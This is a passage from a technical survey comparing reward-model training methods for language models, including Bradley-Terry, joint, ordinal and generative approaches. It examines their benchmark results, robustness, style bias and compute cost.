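Sun and colleagues tested whether the loss needs pairs. They compared Bradley-Terry with their classifier method, which ignores the pairing, on six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning). They ran every combination of these models with two datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts), three ways of choosing which responses to compare, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data, three types of reward model and five random seeds, for a total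 of 12,960 combinations.

To make so many runs practical, they trained small reward models on fixed embeddings and simulated the annotators. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the true scores, and a simulated annotator picked the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the gap between the two responses' true scores and $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability. They then used each trained model to select the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and scored the selected responses with the golden model.

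The classifiers, including one built from decision trees, generally did better than Bradley-Terry. With $\beta=1$, they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. When the researchers varied $\beta$ so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong, the classifiers' performance fell less as the noise increased. Bradley-Terry was better only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong.

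This is surprising because the simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Evidently, a correct model of how the labels arise is not always the best way to learn a ranking from limited, noisy data. Human labels may well be noisier than that 10% threshold, since by the earlier estimate about 16% of InstructGPT's labels went against the majority.

It doesn't follow that developers should switch. In a full-sized reward model, the loss also changes the features the network computes, which an experiment on fixed embeddings can't capture. The best-of-500 test also suits a method that aims only to rank responses correctly.

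The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. With 40,000 comparisons and $\beta=1$, these produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. To find out why, Sun and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. In one, they paired the two middle-ranked responses, which are similar in quality. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while comparisons across prompts still worked. In the other, they paired the best response with the worst, and comparing across prompts made little difference.

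So the benefit comes mainly from larger gaps in quality between responses, as the theory predicted. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were almost as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, so the gaps in ordinary preference data may also be too small. But the simulated annotator scores every response on one scale, so the experiment can't show whether people would be as reliable when comparing responses to different prompts. Developers could instead get larger gaps by sampling more varied responses to each prompt.

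### Both objectives in one network

A model trained on one objective and then the other, as in Wang and colleagues' work, may lose some of what it learned in the first stage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both objectives at once. A single network feeds two output layers. One gives a score for Bradley–Terry training, and the other predicts ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets. Developers can later drop the attribute layer, which leaves an ordinary scalar reward model that takes no extra compute to run.

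The theoretical link between the losses is that accurate scores imply accurate preference probabilities. The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so an error in the gap between two scores changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter as much. If the errors in the two scores are independent and each has mean squared error $M$, the average error in the probability is at most

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{2M}.$$

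For $M=0.16$ that is 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, joint training gives both layers a lower error than training either alone, because both sets of labels help estimate the same network weights. The proof assumes that the same weights are ideal for both tasks, which is doubtful if annotators compare responses by one standard and rate them by another.

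A further theorem guarantees that a response with a high Bradley-Terry score also has a reasonably high average attribute score. It assumes that the two kinds of label are positively related, and it gives only a lower bound:

$$\text{average attribute score}\ \ge\ c\cdot\text{Bradley-Terry score}-\varepsilon.$$

The guarantee is weak if $\varepsilon$ is large, and even if $\varepsilon$ is small, the two layers can rank some pairs differently.

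Joint training on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and the ratings from HelpSteer2 raised the RewardBench score of a reward model based on Gemma 2B from 64.2 to 71.0. With 400,000 comparisons and ratings from UltraFeedback, the score rose from 68.2 to 72.8. Both joint models got fewer than half of the Chat-Hard pairs right, which is worse than random guessing. The baselines were ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained without the ratings, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new objective from that of the extra data.

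A test on unfamiliar prompts separates the two better. The researchers trained on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset and used HelpSteer2 ratings only for responses already in it, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. The joint model then picked the best of up to 405 responses to prompts from Unified-Feedback, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model evaluated its choices.

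The judged quality of the joint model's choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew, while the quality of GRM's choices fell. GRM regularises the reward model by also training it to generate text. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, did worse in this test than using the comparison model alone, so the benefit of joint training seems to depend on shared features. It may also depend on the base model. With the stronger Mistral 7B, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model no longer showed clear signs of failure, although joint training still did better.

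The paper's results don't establish its claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beats one ten times larger. The two models scored 89.0 and 88.8 on RewardBench, a difference well within sampling error, and their training data were not matched. Both were trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, but the smaller one was also trained on 40,000 comparisons. These were used again to train its *gating network*, which sets the weight of each attribute for each prompt.

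That network probably accounts for most of the result. With the same base model and data but a plain average of the attributes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 79.9, perhaps partly because a plain average counts verbosity as a merit on every prompt. That was still well above the 66.0 the same base model scored when trained on the ratings alone, so the comparisons clearly improved the attribute predictions.

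### A distribution over quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) keeps comparisons as the training data but changes what the model predicts. The model reads one response and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities its ordinary output layer gives to those digits. The predicted chance that response A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training maximises this probability for the response the annotator chose.

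Suppose the model gives egg answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives B a 30% chance of a 6 and a 70% chance of a 4. A rating of 7 always wins, and a 5 wins if B gets a 4, so A wins with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.7=0.88$. For best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, the final output is still a single number, the average rating, which is 6.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Using the most likely rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

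A distribution over ratings can have two peaks when annotators disagree, and its range is fixed. But the loss keeps pushing chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, regardless of how good each response is. The paper therefore adds a second method, which labels responses good, normal or bad and pushes their ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

The paper reports improvements of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but the earlier models used different base models and training data. In a matched test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1%. A second matched test used a 7-billion-parameter model and role-playing conversations. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on pairs and three measures of how well the model picks out the best and worst of several responses.

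| Training | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The ordinal loss did only slightly better than the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin term. With the general data added, it scored lower on plain pairwise accuracy, 74.4% against 75.3%. The test had only 500 questions, so differences of this size are hard to tell from noise.

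The quality labels helped more with absolute judgments than with ranking. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they lowered the average score on four reward-model benchmarks from 74.2 to 73.9. But accuracy at placing responses in the right quality level rose from 81.0% to 90.9%, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. These gains would mainly help developers who filter data by a fixed threshold.

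### Win rates and outcome probabilities

Bradley-Terry training estimates how readily something wins comparisons, which can be very different from how often it happens. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a *language world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action, rather than a reward model. The model, based on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reads a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past a protected object and assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes. The researchers calculated the true probabilities by simulating each push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction. At first the model was accurate. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of a hazard was off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

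The researchers then trained the model on comparisons. A judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened, and the Bradley-Terry loss used the logarithm of the model's probability for each outcome as that outcome's score. After this training, the model gave 39% to 43% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulations of that push, up from 0.8%. The judge made no mistakes, and more data didn't help. The shift was already 33 percentage points with 16 comparisons per push, and it was close to the level the researchers had calculated in advance as the best fit to the loss.

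The reason is easier to see in a smaller case, where a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. When it stops on the right, "middle" is closer to the truth than "left", and when it stops on the left, "middle" is closer than "right". Each outcome therefore wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, which assigns the middle a probability of one third. A loss that takes the judge's rule into account avoids this mistake, because "left" beats "middle" only when the cube stops on the left. In the experiment, a model trained with such a loss on the same comparisons put at most 0.6% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred.

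The result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because a reward model's score doesn't have to be the probability of a response. Equal scores for left, middle and right correctly describe how often each wins. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the closer parallel, since it trains a policy's own probabilities on comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss in this experiment is a special case of DPO with a constant in place of the starting policy, but Shi and colleagues did not test the usual form of DPO.

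Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of winning when the compared pairs are a uniform random sample. Shi and colleagues instead drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, and in 107 of 153 cases the best-fitting scores gave a different order. Developers of reward models also compare responses sampled from a policy, so their choice of policy may affect the ranking that the reward model learns.

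### The loss compared with data and base model

The same studies show how much other choices matter. A one-point gain is harder when the benchmark score is already high, so the table also gives the share of remaining errors that each change removed.

| Change | Study | Score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to scaled Bradley-Terry | Wang and colleagues | 91.5 → 92.7 | 14% |
| Standard Bradley-Terry to regression on helpfulness | Wang and colleagues | 91.5 → 93.0 | 18% |
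| Bradley-Terry to ordinal loss, role-play data | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward* | 63.5 → 64.3 | 2% |
| Bradley-Terry to joint training, with ratings added | Zhang and colleagues | 64.2 → 71.0 | 19% |
| Ten times as many comparisons, Bradley-Terry | Zhang and colleagues | 64.2 → 68.2 | 11% |
| General data added to role-play data, Bradley-Terry | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward* | 63.5 → 66.3 | 8% |
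| Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, regression | Wang and colleagues | 88.8 → 92.4 | 32% |
| Gemma 2B to Mistral 7B, regression | Zhang and colleagues | 55.8 → 66.0 | 23% |

The two changes of base model removed the largest shares of errors. By this measure, changing the loss helped more than the small differences in points suggest, but the largest of these gains came from losses that also used more information, such as the strength of a preference or an extra set of ratings. The ordinal loss used the same kind of label as Bradley-Terry, and its gain over Bradley-Terry on the role-play data was much smaller than the gain either method got from more training examples.

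Data quality can have an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard after training on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or the original HelpSteer, and more than 80% after training on HelpSteer2, which cuts the errors by at least half. The datasets differ in size, prompts and type of label, so quality may not explain the whole gap. Chat-Hard is also only a quarter of the overall RewardBench score.

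The source of the labels can also determine which model scores higher. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another scalar model, scored 91.4 on Chat-Hard, against 85.7 for Wang and colleagues' best model. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts where humans supplied the correct answers, but Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts where GPT-4 supplied them. Its training data included judgments by GPT-4, so it may simply have learned GPT-4's preferences.

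## Tests across kinds of input

The complaint that scalar models struggle with diverse inputs could mean that they can't accept some input formats or that they score some inputs inaccurately. The question of format is easier to answer, because a pointwise scalar model, unlike a pairwise one, can score a single response, and a longer conversation, another language or a reference answer only adds or changes text in the input.

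The main dispute is whether the scores stay accurate when the input differs from the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that many reward models, especially scalar ones, get worse when the questions change in subject or difficulty, or the reasoning changes in format.

### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

Liu, Wang and colleagues, who made the complaint, also ran the most direct test. Their generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes *principles*, which are criteria suited to the prompt. For the egg question, one principle might be that giving an exact time matters most. The model then critiques and scores responses according to these principles.

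The idea came from a small experiment on the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench. Gemma-2-27B judged 59.1% of pairs correctly without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o. The team had kept only the GPT-4o principles that led GPT-4o to the right verdict. This filter used the correct answers, so the 68.0% figure is optimistic.

Training had two stages. In the first, the larger model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote three judgments for each example, and for some examples the team gave it the correct answer as a hint. The team discarded wrong judgments, and dropped an example as too easy if all three judgments were right. They then trained Gemma-2-27B on the remaining judgments and about 1.07 million general instruction examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples, with a reward of +1 when the best response got the highest score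 and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, the finished model's average over four sets of tests fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

One of those sets is RewardBench. Two more come from PPE, a benchmark of 18,593 prompts introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). One uses human votes, and the other uses tasks with checkable answers. The same paper found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in RLHF. The fourth, RMB, covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

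### The same base model, subject by subject

For comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the second-stage comparisons, starting from the same Gemma-2-27B base. The table gives accuracy without repeated sampling.

| Test | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 96.7 | 94.1 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 86.2 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 75.7 | 88.0 |
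| RewardBench, Reasoning | 89.8 | 83.8 |
| PPE, human votes | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB, helpfulness, pairs | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| RMB, helpfulness, best of several | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| RMB, harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 |
| RMB, harmlessness, best of several | 33.6 | 57.0 |

The scalar model scored higher than the generative model in seven of the ten rows, and the other three all concern safety. Its lead on checkable answers is largest for code, where it scored 68.8% and the generative model scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing. On pairs that test harmlessness, only the scalar model scored close to guessing.

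Liu, Wang and colleagues fairly call such results domain bias, but a model that does better on chat, reasoning, code and helpfulness and badly on harmful requests has a problem with one subject, not with new inputs in general. The training data may be the cause. The generative model's training also included a larger model's critiques and the general instruction examples, which the scalar model's training did not. Of the generative versions the team tested, the one trained without the general examples had the lowest average, 63.3.

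Data can make a difference of this size between scalar models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another Bradley-Terry model with the same base, scored 94.1 on RewardBench but only 56.6 on PPE's checkable answers, ten points below the scalar model in the table.

The paper seems to have swapped two of its RewardBench totals. The scalar model's four RewardBench scores average 87.1, but its printed total is 81.7. The pairwise scalar baseline's scores average 81.7, but its printed total is 87.1. If the individual scores are right, the scalar model's average over the four sets is 70.0 instead of the printed 68.6, level with the generative model's 69.9.

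Alternatively, the totals may be right and the rows of individual scores swapped. The scalar model's Safety score would then drop to 52.3, but the model would still lead on Chat, Chat-Hard and Reasoning. The same table gives two other baselines identical individual scores but different totals, so it contains at least one copying error.

### One response, many responses and reference answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues used ReaLMistake, a benchmark of responses that may contain errors, to test how well models rate single responses. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen error-free response scores higher than a randomly chosen response with errors. This was 69.3% for the scalar model, 72.2% for DeepSeek-GRM and 65.8% for Gemma-2-27B without reward training.

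The scalar model had two disadvantages in this test. It was not trained on the single-response ratings used to train DeepSeek-GRM, which label correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0. ReaLMistake also has only one response per prompt, so the test compares scores across prompts, whereas Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt. Training the scalar model on those ratings with a cross-entropy loss would have addressed both problems. The three-point gap therefore reflects a difference in training at least as much as a difference between kinds of model.

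A generative model could judge several responses differently depending on whether it is given them in pairs or all at once. On RMB's sets of several responses, switching from pairs to the full list changed DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by only 0.2 points for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. A pointwise scalar model can't have this inconsistency, because it scores each response separately.

Giving DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer raised its accuracy on PPE's checkable tasks from 59.8% to 91.6%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 99.8%. Judging a response with the correct answer available mostly means comparing the two, which a program can often do. The experiment did not include a scalar model given the same answers. A scalar model can read a reference answer in its prompt, but it is unlikely to use one unless its training examples also contain reference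 answers.

### The opposite pattern in HelpSteer3-Preference

A second comparison, by Wang and colleagues, had a different result. They trained both Bradley-Terry models and generative models that follow the DeepSeek-GRM approach on HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 human comparisons. Of these, 46% are general, 22% concern code, 20% are in 13 languages other than English, and 12% concern science and mathematics.

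They tested the models on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult questions. The generative scores below again use no repeated sampling.

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
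| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

The generative model is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, but the base models differ. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The generative approach failed with that base, so Wang and colleagues switched to a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason before it answers.

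The switch probably explains where the generative models did well. With the multilingual data, the generative model scored 91.9 on RM-Bench's mathematics, compared with 82.4 for the scalar model, and 74.7 on code, compared with 66.8. The scalar model scored higher on chat (86.2 to 77.2) and slightly higher on safety. In the DeepSeek experiment, the scalar model had scored higher on mathematics and code and lower on safety. Because the strengths reversed between the two experiments, it is hard to attribute either pattern to the use of a single score.

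The last row is better evidence for the complaint, because adding data made the scalar model worse. Trained on all the parts together, it scored 3.9 points lower on RM-Bench than with the multilingual part alone, and 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than with the English parts alone. The generative model scored only 1.5 points below its best result on RM-Bench and got its highest score on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models adapt better to data with different standards. That may be right, although a scalar model can also detect a prompt's language and could learn a separate standard for each.

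Training on a subject doesn't guarantee accuracy in it. A scalar model trained only on the code comparisons scored 65.5 on the code section of RM-Bench, while one trained only on science and mathematics scored 68.5. The code annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but only correctness counts on the benchmark.

### Scalar models with far more data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the weakness of earlier reward models to narrow or badly labelled data. Its eight models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and were trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million comparisons, over a hundred times as many as were used to train the DeepSeek scalar model.

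The Skywork team drew these comparisons from a pool of 40 million, most of them public. They first processed about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, they found human-checked pairs that the current reward model got wrong and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs after being shown related human-checked examples. The human annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. An automatic process handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs. It accepted labels that the reward model confidently agreed with and processed the others further.

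The smallest of these models averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, nearly the same as the 71.2 of the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 averaged 79.3. It also beat J1-Llama-70B, a generative judge almost nine times its size, by 75.1 to 72.9 on PPE's checkable answers and by 73.4 to 60.0 on JudgeBench. The two models were level on RM-Bench.

This result shows that scalar models can score higher than earlier ones did. It isn't evidence that they are better than generative models, because the generative models in the comparison had much less preference data. The team also compared several variants of their earlier Gemma-2-27B model trained with modified losses, and none had a higher average score than the original.

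Models can do well on a benchmark because its prompts resemble their training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by taking about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations with chatbots. In most of the test, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows some of the leading models. The judges in it are from 2025, and newer ones may well surpass them.

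| Model | Average | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (scalar) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
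| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 |

Both scalar models beat all three judges on safety, where the DeepSeek scalar model had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead in mathematics. "Exact instructions", which tests constraints such as writing without the letter u, was difficult for every model, including the judges.

The Ties questions each have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored nine points below LMUnit, and Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 67.4. Training on comparison data that leave out ties would be expected to cause this weakness. Not all scalar models have it, though. A 70-billion-parameter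 scalar model trained by Malik and colleagues scored 88.3.

Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The prompts are new, but models must also pick the correct response from four instead of two, which could account for about half the drop. If its errors were independent, a model that scores the correct response above any one wrong response 94% of the time would score it above all three only about 83% of the time.

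### Rewording and translation

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect reward models to have trouble with rewording. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nearly every response a reward model scores is new to it, and even a small rewording produces another unseen text. The same is true of any language model, so this doesn't explain why a scalar model would do worse than a generative one.

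In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect 26 reward models. They altered pairs from RM-Bench in ten ways. Five alterations affected the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affected the responses, such as synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) or translation. For each pair, they compared the model's confidence in the better response before and after the change. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

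In the chat pairs, translation caused a statistically significant loss in 22 of the 26 models, synonyms in 20, and extra length in only four. Losses were much smaller in mathematics and code. The table compares a few models, and a negative number means confidence rose.

| Model | Synonyms | Longer | Markdown | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (generative) | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
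| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 0.35 | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (scalar) | 0.45 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (scalar) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (generative) | −0.22 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison because both are Qwen3 models of the same size. The scalar model lost more confidence after translation and synonyms, while the generative one lost more after added length and Markdown. The older 27-billion-parameter scalar model was less affected by translation than either Skywork-Reward-V2 model, despite its lower benchmark scores. So accuracy on a fixed benchmark poorly predicts robustness to such changes.

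Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely more on matching words than on meaning. That is one explanation for the loss of confidence, but a model can lose confidence and still choose the right answer. Scaling up a model's scores also changes its confidence without changing how it ranks any pair of answers. If a question is in English and both answers are in another language, a smaller gap between their scores might be reasonable.

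Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, five with low risk in their audit and five with high risk. For each reward model, they trained one policy on clean data and another on altered data, and GPT-5 compared the two. The policy trained on altered data tended to do worse in these comparisons when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between risk and performance. Choosing models from the two extremes probably made the relationship look stronger than it would across all 26.

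There is less evidence on long conversations. The comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference include an average of 2,638 characters of preceding conversation, nearly four times as much as in HelpSteer2-Preference. But the paper's main results, from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, break accuracy down by subject and style, not by conversation length. It is still an open question whether a score stays accurate after twenty turns.

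### Length and formatting as shortcuts

A reward model can predict many human choices from features that have little to do with quality. Suppose annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry training then gives the longer answer 0.41 extra points, the log-odds of 60%. If a short, correct answer should score 0.3 points higher than a long, slightly wrong one for quality alone, the model will still rank the long one higher.

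RM-Bench tests for style bias by writing each response in three versions: short, long, and long with Markdown. A pair is "easy" if the better response has the more elaborate style and "hard" if the worse one does. Wang and colleagues' scalar model trained on English data preferred the better response 84.6% of the time when both were short. This fell to 59.8% when the worse response was long, and to 54.9% when it also had Markdown. For the scalar model trained on multilingual data, the three figures were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%. The models differ only in their training data, so the data must account for most of the difference in bias.

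Writing a critique doesn't remove the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on easy and hard pairs for both kinds of model.

| Training data | Scalar, easy | Scalar, hard | Generative, easy | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts | 92.1 | 71.1 | 90.5 | 72.1 |
| Multilingual part | 86.5 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 75.1 |
| All parts | 89.4 | 71.9 | 91.2 | 71.2 |

The gap between easy and hard pairs is about the same for scalar and generative models with the English data. With the multilingual data, it is 6.5 points for the scalar model and 15.6 for the generative one. The gap is largest for the scalar model trained only on code, which scored 94.0 on easy pairs and 52.2 on hard ones.

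Choosing different data has therefore given the clearest results of the remedies, but a lower style bias doesn't guarantee a better policy. Wang and colleagues used both scalar models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On Arena Hard, an automatic test with difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The policy trained with the English model also scored higher on MT Bench, which GPT-4 Turbo grades. Automatic judges may favour long answers, and annotators who prefer detail aren't necessarily mistaken, so these scores don't establish which reward model had the better standard.

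### The effect of a new output layer

Another proposed cause is the scalar output layer, which starts with random weights. With $r=w\cdot h+b$ and a gap of $\Delta$ between the two scores, the gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the two hidden states are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,w,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_r}=(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,w.$$

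Every pair pushes the hidden states along $w$, which points in a random direction at the start of training. The first updates may therefore damage features that the language model learned in pretraining. The damage would matter most on unfamiliar inputs, where the preference data contain no examples to correct it. By the same formula, the problem should be smaller if $w$ starts near zero, since the hidden states then hardly move until $w$ has learned a useful direction.

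Keeping the hidden states useful for generating text is one remedy. GRM, the regularised scalar model from the earlier best-of-405 test (it is unrelated to DeepSeek-GRM), adds a text-prediction loss to the comparison loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. It didn't prevent the decline in GRM's choices in that test.

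The audit by Zang and colleagues included a GRM model based on Llama 3 8B and an ordinary scalar model of the same family, FsfairX. The GRM model, which is regularised, lost less confidence when the prompt contained an irrelevant username (0.32 against 0.50) or web link (0.38 against 0.47). Both models had an effect size of 0.55 on translation, and they were almost equal on synonyms. The two models may differ in more than regularisation, so even the results on irrelevant text only suggest that regularisation helps.

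Training the output layer on another task first might also help. That would fit the one-point gain Wang and colleagues got by starting from a regression model, although that model also had extra labels.

Research on *critics* suggests a deeper limit. A critic predicts how likely a half-finished solution is to succeed, and developers usually build it like a scalar reward model. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The scalar critics' errors barely fell with size and varied a lot between runs. Critics that kept the original output layer and wrote out their reasoning improved more reliably. The two kinds of critic differed in both output layer and written reasoning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of replacing the layer.

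Shan and colleagues attribute the failure partly to limited computation. One pass through a network allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Some predictions probably need more, and written reasoning can supply them. A reward model that has to check a long calculation might hit the same limit, but its task is often easier than a critic's because the response it scores is complete and may already show the working.

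Scalar reward models improve with size when they have enough data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models based on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. These models also have a new output layer and score each response in a single pass, so neither feature necessarily prevents a reward model from improving with size.

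## Cost, and whether more computation improves the score

A scalar reward model uses the same amount of computation on a hard input as on an easy one of the same length. This keeps computation low, but leaves no obvious way to improve the score by using more. A generative reward model can use more by writing a longer critique, or several, and the argument for using one depends partly on how much accuracy the extra writing adds.

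### Reading and writing

For each token it processes, a language model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The figures below are calculated from that rule, not measured. Computing a scalar score for a prompt and response totalling 1,000 tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 27 billion × 1,000, or $5.4\times10^{13}$, operations. Writing a 500-token critique increases that by half.

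| Method | Operations | Relative to a scalar score |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | $5.4\times10^{13}$ | 1 |
| One critique of 500 tokens | $8.1\times10^{13}$ | 1.5 |
| 32 separate critiques | $2.6\times10^{15}$ | 48 |

The factor of 48 assumes that the model reads the text again for each critique. A server can store the results of the first reading and reuse them, which would cut the factor to 1 + 32 × 0.5 = 17. DeepSeek-GRM would save less because it shuffles the responses before each critique, so only the results for the text before the first response can be reused.

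Operation counts understate the delay from writing a critique. The 1,000 tokens of the prompt and response already exist, so the processor can work on them in parallel. Each token of the critique depends on the one before it, so a 500-token critique takes 500 passes in sequence, and each pass has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 54 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100 processor can do roughly 300 trillion operations and fetch about 2 terabytes per second. At those rates, reading the text takes 0.18 seconds and fetching the weights 500 times takes 13.5 seconds, so the critique takes 75 times as long as the reading even though it needs half as many operations.

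Generating many critiques at once reduces this waste, because the weights are then fetched once for all of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek point out that eight parallel critiques needn't take much longer than one. The critiques still take up processors that could be used for other work, and the same team accepts that low efficiency hinders large-scale use of generative models in reinforcement learning.

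*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares the computation used by the reward model and the policy. Scoring a response with a scalar model takes considerably less computation than writing it, because the policy has to generate the response token by token. If a generative reward model the same size as the policy wrote a critique as long as each response, the training run would generate twice as many tokens. With 32 such critiques per response, it would generate 33 times as many.

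### Measured times

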